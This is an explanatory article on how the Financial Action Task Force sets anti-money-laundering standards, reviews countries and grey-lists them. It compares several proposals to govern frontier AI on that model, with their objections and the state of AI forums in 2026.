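# Governing AI the way the Financial Action Task Force governs money laundering: standards, peer review and grey-listing

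## How the FATF works and what a copy for AI would need

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris, founded in 1989, that sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and governments change their laws to stay off its public lists of countries that fall short. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have taken an interest in this arrangement because AI's risks also cross national borders and most rules don't apply beyond them.

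### Money laundering

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like honest income. Suppose a drug trafficker has €300,000 in small notes. A bank that received the whole sum at once would ask where it came from. So the trafficker buys a restaurant, adds some of the notes to the till each evening, and deposits the total as payment for meals, many of which the restaurant never served. The restaurant then pays "consultancy fees" to a company abroad that the trafficker secretly owns, and that company lends the money back to the trafficker to buy a flat.

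The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) divides money laundering into three stages. Placement moves the funds away from the crime (the till), layering disguises the trail (the foreign company), and integration returns the money to the criminal from a seemingly legitimate source (the loan).

The scheme depends on the foreign company. If the country that registered it keeps no reliable record of who owns it, investigators at home lose the trail there, however good their own laws are. Strict rules in one country therefore achieve little while another country's are lax, which is the basic case for common standards. The sums are large, with the FATF (2026) putting losses to scams alone at nearly $500 billion in 2024-2025. Nearly 90% of the country assessments in its previous round identified fraud as a major source of criminal proceeds.

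### The organisation today

The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Every G20 country belongs. The FATF still lists Russia as a member, but notes that it suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023.

Most countries take part through nine regional bodies rather than as full members of the FATF. These bodies, which include the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Council of Europe's MONEYVAL, apply the same standards to their own members and arrange the same reviews. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025), all nine are associate members and attend its meetings. The 40 full members make the decisions, informed by the regional bodies' views.

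The members make decisions in the plenary, which meets at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October. It works by consensus, each member country has an equal voice, and the discussions are confidential. At the three-day meeting in June 2026, for example, delegates adopted reviews of Canada and Türkiye, added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to one of the public lists, removed Algeria and Namibia from it, and amended the standard on terrorism sanctions so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026). A president from one of the member governments chairs the plenary for two years. Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom has held the post since July 2026.

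The FATF's secretariat is small, with 68 people in mid-2024, eight of them on loan from their governments, and a budget of about €14.3 million for that year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, provides the secretariat and houses it at its Paris headquarters. The budget understates the cost of running the FATF, and so of copying it, because member governments employ the national officials who chair the working groups, draft the standards and carry out the reviews.

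All of this rests on soft law, rules that states follow without being legally obliged to. Under the FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), member countries commit to "endorse and fully implement" the FATF Recommendations, the 40 standards that countries are expected to put into their own law and practice. They also commit to undergo reviews that the FATF will publish. But under paragraph 48, the Mandate is not intended to create "any legal rights or obligations". A legal commentary on the previous mandate, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*, also noted that the FATF is structured like a conventional international organisation although its founding text remains formally non-binding.

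The FATF's Recommendations are soft law only in the sense that they don't legally bind governments. Once a parliament turns a Recommendation into a statute, the statute binds that country's banks like any other law. The Recommendations also build on binding international law. They require countries to carry out certain UN Security Council sanctions resolutions, and the FATF presses countries to join UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. A body for AI would start with much less binding law to build on.

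### From standard to penalty

According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, the Recommendations cover subjects including the criminalisation of money laundering, the checks that banks and other businesses must make on customers, the transparency of companies, official supervision and cooperation between countries.

Tarvia, an invented country, has a few mid-sized banks and a busy trade in registering companies for foreigners. Under the FATF's standards, every country should know who really owns the companies on its register. Tarvia has a law requiring this, but nobody enforces it. Experts from other governments carry out a peer review, which the FATF calls a mutual evaluation, and rate the country poorly because the register is out of date and prosecutors have brought only two laundering cases in five years. Tarvia is slow to fix these problems, so the FATF plenary places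 it on the grey list, the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and its government agrees to an action plan with deadlines. A New York bank that makes dollar payments for Tarvia's largest bank reviews the relationship. It asks for more documents, then raises its fees, then closes the account. Importers struggle to pay suppliers, and some foreign investors move their money elsewhere. Tarvia's bankers and exporters press the government for reform. Parliament passes new laws, prosecutors bring more cases, assessors visit to check whether the changes are real, and the plenary takes Tarvia off the list.

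The service the New York bank withdrew is correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments for another, often in a foreign currency such as the dollar. Few banks in small countries can do without it. Dropping whole groups of customers or countries, instead of managing the risk of each, is called de-risking.

The FATF does not order any of this. Its *grey list* (2026) opens by saying that the FATF "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures", meaning extra checks on customers from the listed countries, and it rejects de-risking. But it also encourages governments to take the listing into account in their own risk analysis, and governments pass the message on. At the end of October 2026 FinCEN, the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury, told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's stance toward listed countries when reviewing their policies,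 according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank may then close an account it holds for a bank in a small country out of self-interest, because the account may earn little and the penalty for handling dirty money can be very large. The arrangement costs the FATF almost nothing to run, but it lets private firms determine how much a listed country suffers, and they have no particular reason to keep the harm proportionate.

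The FATF puts the worst cases on a separate blacklist, and for these it does call on other countries to act. In October 2026 the blacklist contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, sets out what the FATF asks for. The FATF wants countries to end correspondent banking with North Korea, close any branches of its banks and limit dealings with its people and companies. Such restrictions are known as countermeasures. The FATF also wants countermeasures against Iran, but only stricter checks for Myanmar.

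The grey list is longer and changes more often. It held 22 jurisdictions after the June 2026 plenary and 18 after October's, when Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off. Bulgaria had spent three years on it. Listing does not always end as well as it did in Tarvia. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021, and five years later every deadline in its action plan had passed with work still to do. The FATF acknowledged the country's social, economic and security troubles, and pressure helps only where a government is able to respond.

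### Why AI planners look at this model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on specialised chips in data centres, together called compute. Safety rules for these models differ from country to country. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models that many other jurisdictions do not impose. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, and a thief who steals the model's files can run it anywhere with enough compute. A badly supervised developer, like the trafficker's foreign company, is therefore a problem for people abroad who had no part in choosing its supervisor.

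A treaty would be the traditional remedy, but treaties are slow. Governments must negotiate a text, each must ratify it under its own procedures, and later changes may require a new round of consent. Even a country that ratifies may attach reservations, which exempt it from parts of the text. The FATF has complained that Iran's reservations to the two UN conventions are too broad. Soft law is quicker to revise, which matters for AI because its capabilities change within months. The FATF's change to its sanctions standard in June 2026 needed the agreement of a plenary but no ratification.

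Governments may also fear that if they impose costly safety rules alone, developers and investment will move abroad or a rival state will gain a military lead. Financial centres have faced a milder version of this problem, since a centre that questions its depositors may lose them to one that does not. Grey-listing reduces this disadvantage by making lax rules costly too. If something similar worked for AI, a country would have less to lose by imposing safety rules.

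Whether it would work depends heavily on who the laggards are. Tarvia needed its New York bank far more than the bank needed Tarvia. The companies that build frontier AI are mostly in the United States and China, two large powers that can absorb a good deal of outside pressure and apply some of their own. This is the main reason to doubt that the method carries over, and it bears on nearly every choice a designer would have to make:

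- Who founds the body? A few like-minded governments could agree quickly. Without both the United States and China, though, their rules would miss much of the frontier.
- What does the standard say? The FATF addresses governments, which then regulate banks. An AI standard on the same plan would state what governments must require of developers, such as safety tests before release or protection of models against theft. Its authors would have to write it while the science of such tests is still unsettled.
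- Who rates countries? FATF reviewers are officials with experience of bank supervision, police work or law. Much of the evidence about a frontier model sits inside the company that made it, and a reviewer would need both access to it and the skill to judge it.
- Who decides on a listing? Consensus gives each member a chance to hold out for a friend or for itself.
- What makes a listing hurt? The FATF's strength comes from a chokepoint, a service that many need and few control. Compute is the obvious candidate for AI, since few companies make the most advanced chips. But withholding chips would probably take a government's order, where a nervous bank acts unprompted.
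- Who has a say? None of the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list after October 2026 holds a seat of its own among the FATF's 40 members, although members have appeared on the list in the past. Members have failings as well. In a review of how they regulate lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents, the FATF found seven members, with more than half of the world's GDP between them, below a 50% compliance score.
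- How would anyone know that it worked? New laws are easy to count. Laundered money is hidden by design, and an AI accident that good rules prevented leaves no trace in the statistics.

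## Proposals to govern AI on the FATF model

Since 2023, academics, AI companies and a former FATF official have proposed plans that borrow different parts of the FATF model. Under all of them, governments would apply common standards at home, and under some, outsiders would also judge whether governments do so. None has a ready substitute for the wary banks that penalise listed countries without being told to.

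### An organisation to set standards

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of international AI governance among four possible bodies. Three would respectively assess the science, spread access to AI and carry out safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper cites the FATF as a precedent for this fourth body, along with two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization.

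They place FATF-style monitoring in the middle of a scale of intrusiveness. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, which is a practical reason to start in the middle. The least intrusive option is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The most intrusive is for inspectors to visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Under FATF-style monitoring, outsiders check whether a country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, but the country itself supervises companies.

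Ho and colleagues point out that many non-member states adopt the FATF's standards because they think it is in their interest. To encourage countries to adopt AI standards, Ho and colleagues suggest adding inducements, such as access to advanced models or computing resources for those that take part, and import restrictions for those that don't.

The paper acknowledges that international standard setting is slow, so a small group of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. That group may then find it harder to enlist other countries later. The scope of the standards would also need constant revision, since a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. The paper does not give a full design, and it recommends such an organisation only if the risks are global and countries can't protect themselves alone.

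### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a much fuller design. Robert Trager and Lewis Ho co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent support for the idea. The later paper covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager, Harack and colleagues chose this scope because private companies lead the field and arms control tends to be slow.

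The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would practise jurisdictional certification, approving a country's system of AI regulation and leaving individual firms and models to that country. Suppose an AI company sets up in the invented country of Tarvia. The IAIO would check whether Tarvia had written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them, but it would not test the company's models. It would probably also check whether the system achieved a defined set of outcomes, as the FATF does when it rates countries on 11 "immediate outcomes" as well as on their laws. This second check is meant to catch countries like Tarvia, which had a good law on company ownership but ignored it. The proposal does not specify the outcomes for AI.

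They do sketch what the laws might contain, which is a licence at each of three points:

- A developer would need a licence to train or release a model above a certain size, for example one whose training takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic calculations that a computer performs). It would describe the training method, data and hardware to its regulator in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the project really ran on that hardware.
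- A company that trains models above some amount of compute would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. Its operator would have to account for the chips it bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

The penalty for an uncertified country is lost trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to them. The export restrictions would draw on existing clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which try to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

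Cutting off trade hurts the country that does it as well as the target, so each government would rather leave it to others, and agreements often go unenforced as a result. In the most original part of their design, Trager and colleagues would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. If Tarvia went on buying from an uncertified neighbour, it would risk losing its own certificate and therefore its own markets. Enforcement would then no longer depend on governments acting together, and they would have to act together to avoid it. They say that a similar requirement has worked in parts of shipping regulation. But they also warn that a pact this strict would be harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, the remaining members might drop the requirement or abandon the pact.

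The IAIO would judge countries roughly as the FATF does, but the proposal differs from the FATF model in two ways. First, the FATF names the countries that fail, and the rest are unaffected. The IAIO would name those that pass, so once the trade rules took effect, a country still waiting for its assessment would be shut out along with those that had failed. Second, governments would impose the penalty by law, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that fails.

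The import rule looks like the weakest part of the design. It would require that any AI used to develop a product was trained in a certified country. Aviation regulators have an easier task because aircraft display their nationality. A customs officer can't tell from a chair which model helped to design it, and the designer may have downloaded that model for free. The paper concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control methods would have to develop further.

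The difficulty of enforcing a ban at customs also affects the legal case for it. According to the paper's appendix, World Trade Organization rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security. A government might still have to show that its restriction was necessary. That test weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. AI restrictions would probably pass if they worked, according to the appendix, and an agreed international standard would help. But a ban that customs officers could seldom apply would contribute little to its aim, and the targeted country would raise that objection.

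Under the IAIO, which would certify countries rather than inspect firms, only the national regulator would see inside an AI company. This is an advantage because an inspector may need to know how a frontier model was built to judge it properly, and neither the developer nor its government wants an international official to carry that knowledge to a rival. Some of the risk would remain, because the people who write the standards also need to know the state of the art. A sensible compute threshold, for instance, depends on how efficient the best algorithms have become. The IAIO's proposers suggest that a government could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons for it, as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA while protecting their sources, but they admit that other countries would find this less persuasive.

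The IAIO would, on request, monitor firms directly for small states that can't afford a regulator. To give large states influence as an incentive to join, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. They suggest this because they think the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies.

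As evidence that such regimes work, they cite a rise in the share of countries complying with the FATF Recommendations, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. A footnote adds that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess. The figures therefore support the claim that countries respond to the pressure much more strongly than the claim that their response reduces money laundering.

### Licensing cloud companies

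Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, who co-wrote the paper, worked at Microsoft. The company published its own plan in its 2024 volume *Global Governance*, which also contains chapters by outside experts. In this plan, companies are the ones being judged.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models, would develop common standards. Each government would require developers based in its territory to notify it before training a highly capable model, and later to pass safety tests. Cloud companies would have to know which customers were using very large amounts of compute, as banks have to know who is moving large sums, and report them to their own governments. Governments could then compare these reports with developers' notifications to find any developer that had not notified them. In time, cloud companies would need a licence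 to host work on this scale and would have to refuse developers without approval. Other countries could recognise approval from one government or an accredited assessor.

Microsoft says this framework builds on concepts from ICAO and the FATF, particularly the local application of global standards. The framework borrows most closely from the national laws that make banks check their customers, which are a layer below the FATF. The FATF's own job is to review governments, and the plan includes no equivalent. If one country's regulator approved every model it received, no reviewer would notice, and other countries might accept its approvals. Microsoft, a large cloud company that develops AI, also has a commercial stake in the result.

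The volume gives a good example of why common standards would help. When it appeared, the United States and the EU had similar worries but had chosen thresholds a factor of ten apart. The United States required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act set its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25.

### Growing out of the G7

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, an article for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, proposes that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, expand its Hiroshima AI Process the way the FATF expanded. The G7 created the FATF, whose members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which has produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

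The article suggests AI equivalents for two other parts of the FATF system. The first is the financial intelligence unit, a national agency that analyses reports of suspicious transactions. The FATF encouraged countries to create similar units, and their cooperation gave its principles some force. Shankar thinks AI safety institutes could do the same for the Hiroshima principles. The second is the network of regional bodies. AI equivalents could adapt global standards to local conditions, since the risks from advanced AI may differ between Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

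Shankar doubts that grey-listing and blacklisting would transfer easily to AI safety. Governments might restrict a risky country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but G7 members would first have to agree on AI policy and data protection. Shankar also reports complaints that the FATF produces too many requirements and reacts slowly to new kinds of crime.

Shankar wants the Hiroshima process to ground AI in democratic values but also regrets that China is outside it, and the article doesn't address the tension between the two. The FATF could admit China because its standards cover illicit finance, not how a country chooses its leaders. An AI body that wanted to include China would probably have to keep its standards just as narrow.

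### Judging firms and states together

*The Pope and Anthropic agree* (Wagman, 2026) is a commentary in *Fortune* prompted by a papal encyclical on AI. Shlomit Wagman chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and has evaluated other countries' compliance.

Wagman's main argument is that nuclear weapons are the wrong analogy for AI. States built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites and tested them in verifiable ways, whereas private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. These companies resemble banks, which compete fiercely while sharing risks that no single bank can contain. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, just as a government does.

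The proposal starts with shared commitments on risks where agreement already exists. Governments would turn these into criteria based on real-world results, because detailed technical rules would be obsolete within months. Independent public-private panels would then judge both companies and states. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but insufficient, and wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to support it.

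Wagman's experience gives some weight to the commentary's views on how governments behave under review. But the commentary is short and doesn't say who would impose the costs or what results a panel could observe. It also doesn't discuss the two ways it departs from the FATF, whose reviewers are all officials and rate only countries.

### The proposals compared

| | Who is judged | By whom | Against what | Penalty |
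|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF today | Countries | Officials from other countries | 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes | Public listing, which makes banks wary |
| Ho and colleagues | Countries | An international organisation | Safety standards for advanced AI | Possibly lost access to AI, computing or export markets |
| Trager and colleagues | Countries | The IAIO | Laws, capacity to enforce them, and outcomes | Import and export bans |
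| Microsoft | Developers and cloud companies | Their home governments or accredited assessors | Standards from AI safety institutes | No approval or licence |
| Shankar | Mainly developers | National AI safety institutes | The Hiroshima principles and code | Perhaps limits on a country's access to AI or cloud services |
| Wagman | Companies and states | Public-private expert panels | Results in the real world | Rising costs and lost market access |

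Proposals modelled on the FATF are easy to confuse with plans based on another financial body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private American organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Plans from 2026 would create a similar industry body for AI in the United States. It would judge firms in that country alone, so it could act against a careless American developer but would not assess whether Tarvia supervises its own developers. The two models could coexist. If the United States left the supervision of developers to an industry body, reviewers from a FATF-style organisation would assess how well that body did the job.

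### Objections

Some critics doubt that any single institution can govern AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks and none in overall charge. It argues that people who propose institutional models for AI seldom examine how well the models fit. Its own examination of standard setting concentrates on ICAO and its shipping counterpart, and finds three weaknesses that apply to a copy of the FATF to different degrees.

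They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants will each need their own standards, written by the agencies that already oversee those fields. This is a strong argument against one regulator for all of AI, but it has less force against a body with a narrow remit, for which the FATF is a useful precedent. The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner, writing in Microsoft's volume, describes the FATF as organised around a risk, whereas other financial bodies are organised around an industry. It covers money laundering through banks, property, art and crypto assets. An AI body could likewise cover a single risk, such as help with making biological weapons, across every company whose models might provide it.

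The Carnegie Endowment paper also objects that governments run ICAO, while private companies dominate AI. The same objection applies fully to the FATF. The paper mentions the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit beside governments, as one alternative. Wagman's mixed panels would be another, though they would let the industry help judge itself.

Their remaining objection is that ICAO rests on a treaty with near-universal membership, a model poorly suited to a time when the West is at odds with China and Russia and the United States has difficulty ratifying any treaty. A body like the FATF needs no treaty, but it would still face that rivalry. They expect universal talks to produce weak standards and like-minded groups to write stricter ones, and they warn that dissatisfied states may set up competing institutions. Such competition would be especially damaging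 to the IAIO, because if China and the United States each backed its own certifier, a country rejected by one could apply to the other, and much of the world's trade in AI would continue as before.

Julia Morse, a political scientist who knows the FATF well and also writes in Microsoft's volume, thinks its method suits only some problems. If governments don't yet agree that a risk is serious, they need a scientific panel. If they agree and are willing to act, shared standards may be enough. Standards with outside enforcement, like those of the FATF or ICAO, make sense when the risk is clear and some countries are likely to resist. Even then, the method depends on outsiders that have their own reasons to punish those countries. Banks have such reasons, but chip makers and cloud companies may not. Morse advises governments to start with a topic they broadly agree on, such as biological weapons,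 and leave military AI for later.

Skinner is concerned about accountability, because unelected officials agree the standards of bodies like the FATF and parliaments then come under pressure to turn them into law. Outsiders can't easily find out who sits on the working groups or what interests the members have, which makes it easier for an industry to capture the process. Skinner expects more questions about legitimacy as standards become stricter. An AI body would be more exposed to capture than the FATF because, as Trager and colleagues observe, a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write the standards, and these are largely the organisations the standards would govern.

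## Starting a standard setter without a treaty

The FATF began as the last item on a list of anti-drug measures. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7 and the European Commission met in Paris and issued a declaration of 56 paragraphs. The environment took up ten of its 22 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. In paragraph 53 of the text published by The American Presidency Project, they agreed to convene "a financial action task force" of summit participants and other interested countries. It would assess existing cooperation against money laundering through banks and consider further measures. France would call the first meeting, and the report was due by April 1990.

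The leaders were worried about cocaine and heroin. The UN had put the world's drug proceeds at $300 billion in 1987, according to the FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). Some countries had laws against laundering that money, but many did not.

### Sixteen members and nine months

The G7 and the European Commission added eight countries to the task force, rather than keeping it to themselves or taking the problem to the UN: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. According to the FATF's history, these countries were chosen for their expertise and particular concern with the problem. Switzerland and Luxembourg were also known for bank secrecy. They could have weakened the rules, but rules written without them would have missed much of the money.

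The FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990) describes how three working groups divided the task. One studied statistics and laundering methods, another the law, and the third administrative and financial cooperation. They finished on time, and Hansard (1990) records that the British government had a copy of the report in the House of Commons Library by 19 April 1990. The report assessed the problem, reviewed existing measures and set out the first 40 Recommendations.

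A treaty from the same period progressed more slowly. The UN's 1988 Vienna Convention against drug trafficking requires its parties to make laundering drug money a crime. By June 1992 all except two of the FATF's member governments had signed it, but only ten had ratified it, according to the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992). By then the FATF had issued its standards, surveyed its members on them and begun to examine countries one by one. This comparison somewhat overstates the FATF's advantage, because ratifying a convention binds a state in law, which endorsing a Recommendation does not, and the FATF could borrow from a text that diplomats had already negotiated.

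The FATF also benefited from involving many people who would have to apply its rules at home. About 150 experts from ministries, police and customs agencies, and financial supervisors took part in its work in 1991-1992. The OECD supplied meeting rooms in Paris and, from 1991, a secretariat that began with three full-time staff, so governments didn't have to negotiate over a headquarters or build an administration from nothing.

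The United States gave other governments a further reason to cooperate. It made money laundering a crime in 1986. In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to seek agreements with other countries on keeping records of large cash transactions in dollars, and it provided for shutting the banks of uncooperative countries out of dollar payment systems. Other governments probably found a common standard they could help write more appealing than a series of American demands.

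It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, because much of the available history comes from the FATF itself. In *The History of Fighting Financial Crime*, the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime announces a study of the subject and describes the FATF's roots as "underexplored and, at times, contested".

### Members check one another

In June 1991 ministers extended the FATF for at least three years and told it to monitor its members. It began with self-assessment, in which each member answered yes or no when asked whether it had carried out, or meant to carry out, each Recommendation. The FATF found the answers neither informative nor objective. It then wrote a longer questionnaire about how and to what extent members were carrying out the Recommendations, but members still interpreted the questions differently.

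In September 1991 the FATF agreed a procedure for peer review. At least three examiners, from at least two countries, would study a member's written answers and then visit the country. The secretariat would draft a report, the other members would discuss it, and the plenary would approve it. France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Australia volunteered to be reviewed first.

The FATF kept the full reports confidential and published only summaries. Secrecy presumably made it easier to volunteer and to be frank, but it also kept outsiders from judging whether the examiners had been too lenient. The summary on France, which had just chaired the FATF for two years, called the French system "a real model" but said it was too new to judge whether it worked.

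The founders had written rules that many of them did not yet meet. In 1992 only about a quarter of members required financial institutions to report suspicious transactions, and some prohibited it. About half let institutions warn customers that they were passing information to the authorities. But by 1993 nearly all members had made laundering drug money a crime, and the rest were preparing to. By 1994, 19 members required banks to report suspicions, two years before the FATF required it.

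A European Community directive on money laundering deserves some of the credit for the new criminal laws, which the FATF attributes to its standards and the pressure of peer review. The directive was due to take effect on 1 January 1993, and the FATF expected it to cover 18 of its 26 member governments. Most members therefore faced a binding obligation to implement much of the Recommendations.

### Growing without admitting everyone

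The FATF had 28 members by 1992, including every OECD country, Hong Kong and Singapore. It then stopped expanding to preserve its "efficient functioning". A body that decides by consensus has good reason to stay small, but laundered money would move to whichever countries remained outside.

The regional bodies, which countries began to set up in 1993, were the compromise. They extended the standards to most of the world without requiring 200 governments to meet as one group. They also knew their members' difficulties and could train members' officials. But checking was uneven because each body at first monitored compliance in its own way. By 2004 all of them had agreed to use the FATF's method.

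Full membership grew slowly. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico joined in 1999-2000, Russia and South Africa in 2002-2003, China in 2006-2007 and India in 2009-2010. Indonesia has since become the 40th member (FATF, 2024). China joined about 17 years after the first Recommendations, and several years after the FATF began publicly naming uncooperative countries in 2000.

Most countries encountered the rules only after they had been written. Keeping the founding group small saved years of negotiation in 1990, but the group has had to defend its right to speak for other countries ever since.

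### New tasks and a permanent mandate

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments gave the FATF a second task, combating the financing of terrorism. It already had the officials, the review method and contacts with banks, and by the end of October it had issued eight Special Recommendations. But its approach to money laundering did not fit the new task perfectly. Launderers hide the criminal origin of money, often in large sums, whereas money for terrorism may be honestly earned and the amounts small. The FATF's history puts the cost of planning the attacks at about $500,000. A bank looking for unexplained wealth could easily miss payments on that scale.

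After studying the threat and issuing guidance, the FATF extended its standards in 2012 to cover the financing of weapons of mass destruction, mainly with Iran and North Korea in mind. The new rule only required countries to freeze assets where UN Security Council resolutions called for it. In 2019 the FATF noted that many of its measures against terrorist financing still did not fully apply to weapons programmes.

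None of these extensions needed a treaty amendment. In one case, binding law later followed the FATF's non-binding standard. In March 2019 the UN Security Council required all states to make terrorist financing a crime even when the money has no link to a specific attack, as the FATF had already asked them to do. According to the FATF, this was the first time the Council had written an existing FATF standard into international law.

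The Financial Action Task Force was officially temporary for three decades. Sara De Vido's legal commentary, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*, lists five successive mandates, the first starting in 1989, which ended in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2012 and 2020. A time limit makes a new body easier to accept, because a doubtful government can expect it to lapse. Members must also agree to each renewal, and a reluctant one can ask for something in return.

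In April 2019 ministers made the FATF's mandate open-ended. The FATF had argued that a temporary forum had become a lasting commitment and needed the resources to match. It proposed that ministers meet every four years, but they chose every two. Under the FATF Mandate, each member country pays an equal base fee plus an amount that depends on the OECD's standard scale.

The FATF's legal standing remains unclear because it has no binding founding text. Lawyers disagree about whether states' intentions or general rules of international law determine if such a body can bear legal responsibility, and no international court had considered the question when De Vido wrote in 2015. If the FATF grey-listed a country by mistake, the country's lawyers would struggle to say whether it had a claim against the FATF, its members or nobody. Governments have copied the FATF's design anyway. The Financial Stability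 Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, built a similar system for checking compliance.

### AI forums at the end of 2026

Several AI forums have parts of what the FATF had by 1992. The G7's Hiroshima Process has a code of conduct and, since 2025, a reporting framework, in which developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks and the OECD publishes the answers. This resembles the FATF's early self-assessments, except that companies rather than governments fill in the forms. The Hiroshima framework also has no examiners, which the FATF began sending after it decided, within about a year, that self-assessment was not enough.

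The AI safety institutes, which formed an international network in 2024, employ people with some of the necessary skills. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is small and technical, needs no treaty, and includes the United States but not China. Members have tested models together to compare their methods, but they don't rate one another's governments. The new name suggests that the network's purpose is measurement more than rule-making.

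The UN has the widest participation. In 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 170 countries came to the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented its first assessment. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call Geneva an important first step but complain that the scientists and the diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel for scientific evidence before the next round in May 2027. The FATF, by contrast, put its study of laundering methods and the rules it drafted into a single report in its first year.

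Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also ask the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the Hiroshima code and the commitments that companies made at Seoul in 2024. They want a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to attend. If the plan worked, the UN would avoid the FATF's problem of persuading latecomers to accept rules they did not help write, but 170 governments will find it much harder than a small group would to agree on anything strict.

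The nearest parallel to the 1989 Paris summit was the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026. According to the G7 Research Group, founders and chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the leaders for a working session for the first time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with other democracies. The Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the FATF as a precedent and urges leaders to accept only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

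Brookings also proposes that the standards cover competition and developers' access to computing power. The FATF at first targeted only drug money, which few governments wanted to defend. If an AI body took on market power from the start, its members would have much more to argue about, and the companies whose cooperation it needed would have more reason to resist.

Reports differ on what the leaders agreed. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* says they discussed access to AI and common principles but adopted no joint declaration. It also says President Macron announced that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards in the coming months. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes a joint statement that tasked officials with assessing the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity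 and jobs. The two reports may refer to different texts. Either way, the result was looser than the 1989 decision, which named a convenor, a subject and a deadline for a report on further measures. Also unlike in 1989, the call for an American-led body at Evian came from a company.

| | Standards | Reviewers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF in 1992 | 40 Recommendations to governments | Officials from other members | Criticism by fellow members |
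| Hiroshima Process | Code of conduct for developers | None, as developers report on themselves | Publicity only |
| Network of AI institutes | Shared testing methods | Technical staff, who test models | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue | A baseline proposed | Scientists, who assess evidence | None |
| G7 after Evian | A standards body and a platform proposed | Undecided | None yet |

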